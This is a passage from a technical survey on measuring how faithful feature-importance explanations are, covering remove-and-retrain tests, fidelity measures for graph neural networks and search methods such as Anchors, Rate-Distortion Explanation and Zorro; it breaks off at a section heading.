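In one experiment, replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

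Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It evaluates an explainer in four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the importance that the explainer gives them.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, five times over to average out chance differences.
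4. Compare the drop in test accuracy with the drop after removing random pixels.

A good explainer should cause a steeper drop in accuracy. In a test on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining the model, which made the useless ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

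Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network they test is no longer the one that produced the explanations. If two inputs carry the same information, the new network can learn to use the second after the first is removed, even if the original relied only on the first. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that the procedure takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct label, since the pattern of removed inputs can reveal the class. ROAR also scores an explainer over a whole dataset, so it can't replace the agreement score of a single explanation.

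ROAR results also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total size, though neither choice of pixels contains any information about the model. They then blurred the importance maps of real explainers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet the blurred maps scored better on ROAR in 76 of 81 comparisons. A better ROAR result may therefore only mean that an explainer marks compact regions.

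### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker and colleagues gave the wrong reason for concern. For a single trained model, the prediction clearly changed because someone replaced the inputs and the model responds differently to the new ones. The question of what would have happened if the new inputs had been familiar is about a different model.

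Their own objection is that the model's response to a replaced input may have nothing to do with what the model learned. Suppose a language model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and its predictions are then explained by swapping the word for a special mask token. The mask never appeared in the training data for this task, so that data didn't determine the model's answer to it. The answer depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and it affects every explanation, even though readers expect explanations to reflect what the model learned from data.

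One proposal is to train the model on masked inputs so that they resemble its training data. Each training batch contains a second copy of every text, with most of its words masked at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, such as deleting them, masking them or setting their internal representations to zero. In ordinary models, those differences were as large as 10 points.

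The special training also changed the explainers' results. Hase and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence fell when it kept only the selected words, with a smaller drop being better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the best of a set of randomly chosen explanations raised confidence by 1.5 points with the ordinary model but lowered it by 15.4 points with the specially trained one. Anchors, a method that searches for words that almost always keep the prediction, did better than the explainer LIME with the ordinary model (a drop of 11.9 points against 20.0) but worse with the specially trained one (31.0 against 27.1). Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that pushes the confidence towards 1 or 0. Any search for sets with high agreement scores can exploit the same weakness.

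Madsen and colleagues extend this approach by masking anywhere from none to all of the words during training. They then test statistically whether the model's internal activations on the masked texts differ from those on masked validation data. A low p-value shows that the texts are off-distribution, but a high one can't prove that they aren't.

This is a convincing solution for anyone who trains their own model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model that someone else trained without masks. A model that has learned what a mask means also treats the masked input as missing, so the method doesn't test for irrelevance in Funke and colleagues' sense. To test whether the input's value matters, one would have to train the model on inputs with randomly resampled values instead.

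### Filling in with a generative model

A generative model can fill in the unselected inputs without any change to the classifier. Frye and colleagues train one to generate these inputs given the selected ones, which approximates conditional sampling on data too complex for exact matching. For images, an inpainting network can similarly complete a picture from its visible part.

The results then depend on the generator as well as the classifier, which is why Kolek and colleagues decided against inpainting in their work on image classifiers. If a generator always paints a car when given a traffic light, an explanation of the prediction "car" could consist of the traffic light alone. It would be impossible to tell whether the car's pixels were unimportant to the classifier or the generator had put them back. This repeats the copied-feature example, with the generator restoring x1 from x2. Kolek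 and colleagues instead use random noise with the mean and spread of the image's coefficients, and accept that the resulting images don't look real.

Hase and colleagues also tested a generative option for text, in which a language model proposes replacement words and the classifier's predictions are averaged over them. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method. They took this as a sign that the texts were more off-distribution, which is doubtful because a replacement can change the correct label while leaving the text ordinary. If the language model turns "a great film" into "a terrible film", a good classifier should change its answer.

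### How much the choice changes the ranking of explainers

The choice of replacement can change which explainer scores higher. For the graph attention network on Cora, GNNExplainer scores 0.95 when the unselected inputs are replaced with zeros and 0.66 when they are replaced with random observed values. PGM-Explainer, which selects only nodes, scores 0.90 and 0.77 in the same experiment, so it ranks below GNNExplainer with zeros but above it with random values.

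Picard and colleagues compared over 15 explainers on more than 2,000 photographs with the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first and records how fast the class score falls. The ranking of explainers changed considerably with the replacement values, which included noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. They also proved that the best explainer differs between replacements even for a linear model. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs with weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.1 and 1. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 1 respectively, so the second input looks more important. Adding noise with an average of ½ changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first looks more important.

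The reverse procedure, insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. It is closer to a test of sufficiency, and its rankings of explainers were much more stable across 11 types of replacement. Picard and colleagues don't find this stability reassuring, because explainers get 80% of their insertion score while the image is still far from anything in the training data. Explainers therefore score well mostly by moving the image out of that region quickly. An agreement test of a small selected set also runs the model on mostly replaced inputs, so stable rankings there could have the same cause.

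They conclude that a good replacement should remove information and keep the image close to the training distribution. None of the existing options they tested, including inpainting, did both. They propose optimising a replacement image for each model until the activations in the model's second-to-last layer are zero, which improved the trade-off between the two goals.

*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explainers for models that read documents, chooses replacements by a simpler rule. It replaces between 10% and 80% of the inputs at random and, for each type of input, picks the replacement that affects the model's performance least. This was the mean for images and a vector of zeros for the positions of words on the page. However, a replacement may have little effect because it leaves the information in place. In an agreement test, such a replacement would raise the score of every explanation,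 including the empty one.

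## Resampling the rest of a graph

In a table or an image, the unselected part of the input is a list of values, and an evaluator only has to decide what to replace them with. The unselected part of a graph also contains edges, and RDT-Fidelity leaves all of them in place. A high score therefore shows that the other feature values hardly affect the prediction as long as the edges stay the same. It is not evidence for or against a structural claim, such as that the model predicted a class because five nodes form a ring.

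Some standard test datasets have no informative features. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses BA-2Motifs, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs. Each is a random 20-node graph with a five-node house or ring attached, and the model predicts which one is attached. Every node has the same features, a list of ten ones, so resampling from the feature columns leaves the graph unchanged. Every explanation, including the empty one, therefore has an RDT-Fidelity of 1. Rathee and colleagues use other measures of sufficiency and necessity in their benchmark when an explanation consists only of nodes or edges.

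Edges are harder to resample than features. The nodes of one graph have no counterparts in another, so evaluators have no column of observed values to draw from. Removing an edge can also change how the GNN weights the remaining edges. Most evaluators therefore delete edges instead of replacing them.

### Deleting everything else

The most common test deletes the whole complement and runs the model on the explanation alone. Let p_y(G) be the probability that the model gives to class y for the graph G, and let S be the selected subgraph. Then

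Fidelity−(S) = p_y(G) − p_y(S).

Lower values are better. A value of 0 means the subgraph alone gets the same probability as the full graph, and a negative value means it gets a higher one.

A second version compares classes:

Fidelity−(S) = 1{Φ(G) = y} − 1{Φ(S) = y}.

If y is the class that the model predicted for G, the first term is always 1, and Fidelity− is 1 minus the validity of S, with edges deleted instead of inputs set to zero. Averaged over many graphs, 1 − Fidelity− is the share of explanations that preserve the prediction on their own. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists this share as the probability of sufficiency.

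Zheng and colleagues instead take y to be the correct label, which matters when the model is wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies G but classifies S correctly. The formula then gives −1, a better score than the 0 for an explanation that reproduces the mistake, even though an explanation of a mistaken prediction should reproduce it. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values, but using the predicted class is a simpler way to measure agreement with the model.

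Papers define Fidelity+ and Fidelity− differently. In the more common usage, which the rest of this discussion follows, Fidelity− is the drop after deleting the complement and concerns sufficiency, while Fidelity+ is the drop after deleting the explanation and concerns necessity. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the names this way, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) nearly swaps the two, describing Fidelity+ as starting from an empty input and adding the most important features first, and Fidelity− as removing the most important edges first. A reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which part of the graph the evaluator deleted.

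### Two ways to delete an edge

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the messages from its three neighbours, which are 3, 6 and 9. If an evaluator deletes the last two edges, only one neighbour is left and the average is 3. If the evaluator suppresses the last two messages instead, the node still divides by three and gets 1.

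The two operations give the same result in GINs, a type of GNN that adds up messages without weighting them. They can differ in GCNs, which scale each message according to how many neighbours the two nodes have, and in GATv2, which uses attention weights that add up to 1. On small untrained models, Di Mauro and colleagues found gaps in the raw class score of up to 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, and none for a GIN.

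They then ranked the edges of test graphs with two explainers, one using structural deletion and the other message suppression, and evaluated both rankings under both operations. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking did better under the operation its explainer had used. An evaluator can therefore favour an explainer unintentionally. They deleted the explanation in these experiments, but the same ambiguity arises when an evaluator deletes the complement, which has many more edges when the explanation is small.

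*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared a similar pair of options on six datasets. Hard removal takes edges and nodes out of the graph, and soft removal sets edge weights to zero. The three best explainers differed between the two on five of the six datasets.

The right operation depends on the question. Structural deletion suits a question about a relation in the world, such as a missing chemical bond, and message suppression suits a question about information flow inside the network.

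### Fragments that the model has never seen

Deleting the complement usually leaves a graph unlike anything in the training data. For example, one version of MUTAG has 4,337 molecules, and chemists associate a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms with mutations. This group has only two edges, while the model was trained on whole molecules. Amara and colleagues found that a GIN trained on MUTAG gave the explanations of toxic molecules internal representations closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones.

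As a result, a wrong explanation can have a better Fidelity− than the right one. Zheng and colleagues give an example from MUTAG in which the known chemical group has a Fidelity− of 0.627, meaning that the model loses most of its confidence when given only that group. A deliberately wrong subgraph that contains no information about the label has a Fidelity− of −0.030, which is almost perfect.

Amara and colleagues found the same problem across datasets. They used a version of Fidelity− rescaled so that 1 is best. On all but one of the datasets with planted or known explanations, those explanations scored only about 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, randomly chosen edges scored highest. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the inverse of the known explanation scored highest, with the important edges marked unimportant and vice versa. They acknowledge that they can't tell from these scores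 whether the fragments confused the model or the model relied on something other than the known explanation.

A low score can therefore reflect poor generalisation to perturbed graphs instead of a poor explanation. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that fidelity cannot show whether a drop in the model's confidence comes from off-distribution edits. Many evaluations still ignore the problem. Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency, 14 of which did not account for off-distribution graphs. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) still compares explainers by plain Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−.

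It is less clear that the score is wrong in such cases. Zheng and colleagues construct an example in which all graphs have many random edges and some also contain a ring through all the nodes. With 100 nodes and an edge between half of all pairs, a typical graph has about 2,475 random edges. The classifier predicts class 1 if the graph contains the ring and has at least 1,250 edges. Almost every graph in the data has enough edges, so the ring alone separates the classes. But the ring by itself has only 100 edges, so the classifier assigns it to class 0 and Fidelity− takes its worst possible value.

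Zheng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the measure, since the ring contains all the information about the class. But the classifier also checks the number of edges, so the ring alone is not enough for it. Fidelity− correctly measures how the classifier responds to an isolated ring, and is misleading only as evidence about how the classifier distinguishes the graphs it normally receives.

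### Deleting a random share of the edges

Zheng and colleagues propose robust fidelity, which deletes only some of the complement, so that the perturbed graph stays closer to the data. Let E_α(G∖S) be a random selection of the unselected edges that keeps each one with probability α and deletes it otherwise. Robust Fidelity− is

Fid_α,−(S) = E[p_y(G) − p_y(S ∪ E_α(G∖S))].

To compute it for one graph, an evaluator

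1. separates the edges of the explanation from the rest,
2. keeps a random share α of the rest,
3. puts the explanation back, runs the model and records the drop in the probability of class y,
4. repeats this M times and averages the drops.

Setting α = 0 removes every unselected edge and gives ordinary Fidelity−, while setting α = 1 removes none and gives every explanation a perfect score of 0. Zheng and colleagues use M = 50 and α = 0.9, which deletes about a tenth of the unselected edges in each run. If the evaluator counts how often the predicted class stays the same instead of averaging probabilities, the result is an agreement score that uses random edge deletion in place of random feature values.

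Zheng and colleagues' main experiment tests whether the measure ranks explanations correctly. They start from the planted or known explanation of each graph, delete a share of its edges and add a share of irrelevant ones. Each share takes six values from 0 to 0.9, and each combination gets ten random explanations. The correct ranking is by edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the known one. For each share of added edges, they compute the rank correlation between the measure and the edit distance, and they average the results. Since Fidelity− should rise as the explanation gets worse, its ideal correlation is 1.

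| Model | Dataset | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust fidelity ranks the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while the ordinary measure ranks them in the wrong direction in four. The correlations weaken as α falls and the evaluator deletes more edges. In the MUTAG example above, robust fidelity ranks the known group above the wrong subgraph, though only by 0.303 to 0.352. The robust measures take 4 to 17 times as long as the ordinary ones because they require repeated runs.

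The exception is a GIN on Tree-Grid, where both measures improve as the explanation gets worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GINs generalise poorly on this kind of task because they were designed to classify whole graphs. But this GIN classified 97% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 94% for the GCN. It may instead have learned to recognise the nodes without using the whole planted grid, in which case the "correct" ranking would be wrong for this model. Zheng and colleagues assume that an accurate model relies on the planted pattern, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

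Keeping most of the complement also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a classifier detects triangles without error, and the graph to explain contains exactly one. The prediction survives only if all three of the triangle's edges do. Selected edges always survive, and each of the others survives with probability α, so the agreement scores are:

| Triangle edges selected | α = 0 (delete all) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
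|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.9, explanations are ranked correctly and partly correct ones get some credit, but even an empty explanation keeps the prediction 73% of the time. If the graph contains two separate triangles, an empty explanation keeps it 93% of the time, because at least one usually stays intact. Robust fidelity with a high α is therefore good for comparing explanations of the same graph, but a high value is weak evidence that the selected edges are enough by themselves to produce the prediction.

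In 2023, Fang and colleagues took a different starting point with OAR (out-of-distribution-resistant adversarial robustness). *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes the ideal quantity as the smallest adversarial change to the structure of the complement, the part of the graph outside the explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, an attacker who can alter only the edges in that part should find it hard to change the prediction. Searching for the smallest change is difficult, so OAR uses random perturbations instead and gives less weight to results from graphs unlike the original data.

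The random version no longer measures the worst case. The reweighting also requires an estimate of how typical each perturbed graph is, and errors in that estimate affect the score. SimOAR is a simplified version of OAR. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) groups it with robust Fidelity− because both remove edges from the complement.

### Fine-tuning the model on damaged inputs

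Another way to deal with off-distribution graphs is to train the model on damaged inputs, as Hase and colleagues did with text. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, argue that robust fidelity doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models give unreliable answers after even a small change, and deleting a fixed share of a large complement still removes a lot.

Their method fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a share β of the elements. The evaluation then never removes more than the model saw removed during fine-tuning. If the input has n elements and the explanation has s, the share of the complement that the evaluator removes is

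α⁻ = min(α⁻_orig, βn/(n − s)),

where α⁻_orig is the share originally intended. Here α⁻ is the share removed, whereas α in the formula for robust fidelity is the share kept. Suppose an input has 100 elements, the explanation has 20, and the evaluator wants to remove half of the other 80. With β = 0.1, the limit is 10 elements, so α⁻ falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

Because the masks used for fine-tuning don't depend on any explainer, one fine-tuned model can be used to evaluate every explainer, and the pattern of removed elements can't reveal the label as it can in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test for images. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text by degrading good explainers, and found that it recovered their correct order better than earlier measures did. They also report that ordinary fidelity sometimes rated random explainers above those that matched the known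 explanation.

F-Fidelity has two drawbacks. Like ROAR, it evaluates a different model from the original. Its limit on removal also has the same effect as a high α in robust fidelity. Most of the complement stays in place, so even a poor explanation can preserve the prediction.

GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues propose, adapts ROAR to graphs. It removes an explainer's top-ranked edges in steps of 10%, and at each step it fine-tunes the existing model instead of training new ones from scratch. The score at a removed share t is

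GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the share t.

A high score means that the removed edges contained information that the model couldn't recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

A 40-point drop in accuracy adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it comes with the first tenth of the edges, but only 0.08 if it comes with the last step in the sum.

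Amara and colleagues conclude from these scores that many popular explainers, including those based on gradients, do no better than a random choice of edges. The scores are more direct evidence about how informative the edges are for the task than about the original model, because the fine-tuned model can switch to other edges with the same information, as in ROAR. GInX-Eval also deletes the explanation and keeps the rest of the graph, so it is closer to a test of necessity than of sufficiency. It can show that a low fidelity score was caused by unfamiliar graphs, but it can't replace an agreement score for a single explanation.

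### Swapping in part of another graph

Deletion only produces subgraphs of the original graph, which limits every deletion test of sufficiency, and fine-tuning can't remove this limitation. When the triangle detector is given a graph with no triangle, it predicts "no triangle". Deleting edges can't create a triangle, so the prediction stays the same whichever edges the evaluator deletes. Every subgraph therefore gets a perfect score, including a single edge and the empty set.

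The same happens with any classifier that detects a pattern, on every graph that lacks the pattern. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a dataset of 750 artificial graphs, half of which contain triangles. They make the other half by generating graphs with triangles and removing one edge from each triangle. If the classifier is perfect and the evaluator deletes everything outside the explanation, an explainer that always returned the empty set would score 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. Its average agreement would be 0.5, all of it from the graphs without triangles, where any explanation would score 1.

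*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a related group of subgraphs that matter only because the model can reproduce its prediction from them. It calls them "trivial explanations" and warns that they can be counter-intuitive. In the triangle example, a single edge would be a strange explanation of why the model found no triangle.

The Suf measure of Azzolin and colleagues replaces the complement instead of deleting it. The evaluator keeps the explanation S and joins it to C′, the complement that remains when the explanation of another graph is taken away. Written as an agreement score, this is

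A_swap(S) = Pr(Φ(S ∪ C′) = Φ(G)),

where the probability is over the choice of the other graph. This is the closest graph equivalent of filling the unselected inputs from a whole row of a dataset, and it can produce unrealistic combinations in the same way. (Azzolin and colleagues also propose a measure, EST, that combines several types of perturbation.)

Swapping makes the test informative for the graph without a triangle. If 40% of the swapped-in complements contain a triangle, the model changes its prediction for those, and the agreement score falls to about 0.6, or possibly slightly lower if joining the two parts creates new triangles. The score is about the same for every small subgraph, because no small part of a graph can guarantee that the rest has no triangle. For a graph with one triangle, selecting the whole triangle gives a score of 1, and selecting nothing gives about 0.4.

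| Graph | Selected set | Delete the complement | Swap the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triangle | nothing | 0 | about 0.4 |
| One triangle | the triangle | 1 | 1 |
| No triangle | nothing | 1 | about 0.6 |
| No triangle | any one edge | 1 | about 0.6 |

The result depends on which nodes the evaluator connects and how many edges they add when swapping in part of another graph, since two graphs have no natural points of attachment. The explainer also affects which complements are available. Suppose half of the other graphs contain one triangle each. If the explainer selects the triangle in a fifth of those graphs, it remains in the complements of the other four fifths, which gives the 40% above. If the explainer improves to always selecting the triangle, none of the complements contains one, and the graph without a triangle again scores 1 for every subgraph. An evaluator who compares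 several explainers can avoid this dependence on the explainer by using the same set of swapped-in parts for all of them.

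## Algorithms that search for small sufficient sets

Scoring one selected set takes a few hundred runs of the model, but there are far too many sets to score them all. A median computational graph in Cora has 19 nodes and 1,433 word features, which gives 2^1452 possible sets. Finding the smallest δ-sufficient set is also intractable in the worst case. Practical methods therefore examine a tiny fraction of the sets. They add inputs one at a time, remove them one at a time, or give each input a weight and adjust it by gradient descent.

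### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, build an explanation by adding conditions to an if-then rule. An example is "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts 'positive'". The precision of a rule A is

prec(A) = E[1{f(z) = f(x)}], with z drawn from D(z|A),

where x is the original input and D(z|A) is the distribution of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. This is the agreement score, with a rule in place of the selected set. For tables, the method keeps the values that the rule mentions and takes the rest of the row from a random item in the validation data. For text, it replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, and for images it pastes another picture over the unselected regions.

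A condition can also be a range, such as a credit score of at most 649, so one rule can apply to many applicants. A rule's coverage is the probability that a random input from D satisfies it. If several rules are precise enough, Anchors prefers the one with the highest coverage, which is not always the shortest. For example, one condition met by 1% of inputs has less coverage than two independent conditions each met by half of inputs, which together cover 25%. Coverage can take a lot of computation, however, and *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that the default implementation for text minimises the number of conditions instead.

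The simplest version of the search takes a model, an input, a distribution D and a precision threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Form a candidate rule for each condition that could be added.
3. Run the model on random samples to find the candidate with the highest precision.
4. Keep sampling that candidate until its confidence interval lies entirely above or entirely below τ.
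5. Return the rule if the interval lies above τ. Otherwise, go back to step 2 and extend it.

In step 3, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of candidate as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one run of the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. Giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste runs on poor ones.

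Their bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. At each step it takes one more sample for the candidate with the highest average so far and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance, 0.1 in their experiments. For example, if the first candidate's interval runs from 0.88 to 0.97 and the second's from 0.80 to 0.95, the difference is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, so sampling stops. The chosen candidate's true precision is then within 0.1 of the best with a probability of at least 95%. An earlier version, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), used Hoeffding bounds for the same purpose.

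This greedy search can't undo a bad early choice. The full version of Anchors therefore keeps the ten best rules in each round, which is called beam search. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. Adding a condition can't raise coverage, so the search also discards any candidate that covers less than the best rule found so far. The search always ends, because a rule that matches the whole input has a precision of 1. Each explanation in the paper took a few seconds to a few minutes, but distinguishing two candidates with nearly equal precision can require a very large number of samples.

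The search can also return a rule of little use. For one person in a census dataset, the model put the probability of an income above $50,000 at 0.57. Almost any change to the input reversed this prediction, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve attributes.

### Rate-Distortion Explanation

Anchors needs only the model's predictions. With access to the network's weights, one can also use gradients, which point to improvements in all the inputs at once. Macdonald and colleagues do this in Rate-Distortion Explanation by replacing the set S with a vector s that gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. The altered input becomes a blend,

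y = x ⊙ s + n ⊙ (1 − s),

where n is random noise. A weight of 1 keeps the original value, a weight of 0 replaces it completely, and a weight of 0.5 averages the two. The sum of the weights, or L1 norm, takes the place of the size of the set, and the method minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁,

where D(s) is the distortion and λ is the price of one unit of weight. Raising a weight is worthwhile only if it lowers the distortion by more than λ per unit, so inputs with little influence end up at 0.

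The method computes D(s) at every step using the layer-by-layer approximation of the mean and variance described earlier, which avoids drawing thousands of samples. For example, suppose a pixel has the value 1 and a weight of 0.5, and the noise has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The blended pixel then has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b transforms a mean μ and covariance Σ exactly into Wμ + b and WΣWᵀ.

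The ReLU function, which sets negative values to 0, needs an approximation. If its input is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its output has the mean

σφ(μ/σ) + μF(μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and F is its cumulative distribution function. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.399, and a similar formula gives a variance of 0.341. Half of the outputs are exactly 0, so the output isn't normally distributed, but the method treats it as normal with this mean and variance when it moves on to the next layer. One version of the method ignores correlations between neurons and tracks only their variances. The other carries a simplified covariance matrix of rank 30.

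The algorithm takes a network, an input, the price λ, and the mean and covariance of the training images, which define the noise. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set every weight to 0.2.
2. Pass the mean and variance of the blended input through the network to get D(s).
3. Compute the gradient of D(s) + λ‖s‖₁ with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient, and reset any that leave the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
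5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

Each repetition requires a forward and a backward pass that carry variances as well as means. The method only works for networks whose layers have formulas for computing both. Kolek and colleagues later estimated the distortion from random samples instead, which works for any differentiable model.

Unlike Anchors, this search has no threshold for agreement. The user sets λ and accepts the resulting distortion. Macdonald and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for photographs after testing values on one image from each dataset. The result is a soft mask, so someone must also choose a cut-off for which weights count as selected. A low distortion for the weights doesn't guarantee a low distortion for the selected set. If every weight were 0.5, for example, the network might still recognise the faint image showing through the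 noise, but any cut-off would select either the whole image or none of it.

### Zorro

Zorro, which Funke and colleagues designed for graphs, selects whole nodes and features directly to reach a high RDT-Fidelity. It takes a trained GNN, the node to explain, a threshold τ (0.85 or 0.98 in the experiments), a number K of candidates (10) and a number of random samples per score (100).

The first choice needs a special rule. A node without any selected features fixes no entries of the matrix, so every node would get the same score at first. Trying all pairs would take 27,227 scores for the median graph in Cora. Zorro instead scores each node with all features selected and each feature with all nodes selected, which takes 1,452 scores. The full procedure is:

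1. Rank the nodes and the features by these scores.
2. Select the single node or feature with the highest score. If it is a node, the next choice must be a feature, and vice versa.
3. Take the K highest-ranked remaining nodes and the K highest-ranked remaining features, and score the current selection with each of them added.
4. Add the one that gives the highest score.
5. Stop if the score is above τ. Otherwise, return to step 3.

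The initial ranking requires about 145,000 runs of the GNN for the median graph, and each later addition requires 2,000. Explanations for a graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora typically had about 5 nodes and 15 features at τ = 0.98, so the ranking accounts for most of the runs. Funke and colleagues prove that the running time grows in proportion to the larger of the number of nodes in the computational graph and the number of features. It doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph, although dense graphs have large computational graphs. In a dataset of Amazon products, the median computational graph for a two-layer GNN has 708 nodes. On a small artificial dataset, Zorro took 7 seconds per node at τ = 0.85 and 15 seconds at τ = 0.98.

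Funke and colleagues also tried scoring all the remaining nodes and features in step 3, but the results were no better and sometimes worse. They found cases where no single addition raised the score. The initial ranking helps in these cases because it measures each element together with many others.

Sparse inputs can also cause problems. *Improving Zorro Explanations for Sparse Observations with Dense Proxy Data*, by Mazur, Artelt and Hammer, applies Zorro to a network that steers a taxi around a 5 × 5 grid. Each observation has 100 entries, at most three of them nonzero. Of 1,101 explanations, 519 were identical to the observation and 80 were empty. Each explanation is Zorro's mask multiplied by the observation, so any selected zeros disappear. An explanation can therefore match the observation even if Zorro didn't select every entry. If Zorro selects only zeros, the explanation is empty,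 even though the network may have relied on the fact that a square had no passenger.

### Removing inputs instead of adding them

Anchors and Zorro build explanations by adding elements, which works poorly for inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a model returns 1 exactly when two random bits match. Fixing either bit alone leaves the agreement score at ½, while fixing both raises it to 1. A search that adds one bit at a time therefore ranks neither bit above an irrelevant input.

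For this reason, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start with the full input. They look for sufficient input subsets, which keep the model's score for a class at or above a threshold when every other input takes its average value. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Replace one input at a time with its average, always choosing the input whose replacement lowers the score least, until none of the original values are left.
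2. Restore the inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one replaced, and stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

The first phase continues even after the score falls below the threshold, because replacing more inputs may raise the score again and reveal a smaller sufficient set. For p inputs, this phase takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model, or 500,500 for a text of 1,000 words. Dropping any single input from the resulting set makes it insufficient, but the algorithm doesn't check whether dropping several at once would leave it sufficient.

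Once it has found a set, the algorithm removes that set and repeats the search on what is left, until the remaining inputs no longer support the prediction. This makes the result less dependent on the order of removal. In the earlier example f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), with input (1,1,1) and replacement value 0, the search finds {x2, x3} and then {x1} if it removes x1 first, and the same two sets in the opposite order if it removes x2 first. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the result of a search that returns only one set can depend strongly on the order of removal. Zorro has a similar variant that looks for further explanations among the remaining nodes and features. It found between 2 and 10 of them for about half of the 300 nodes tested.

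Because the replacement is fixed, each set needs only one run and its score has no random error. Carter and colleagues rejected random replacements partly to avoid this error. However, a fixed replacement guarantees only that the resulting set is valid, not that it has a high agreement score.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

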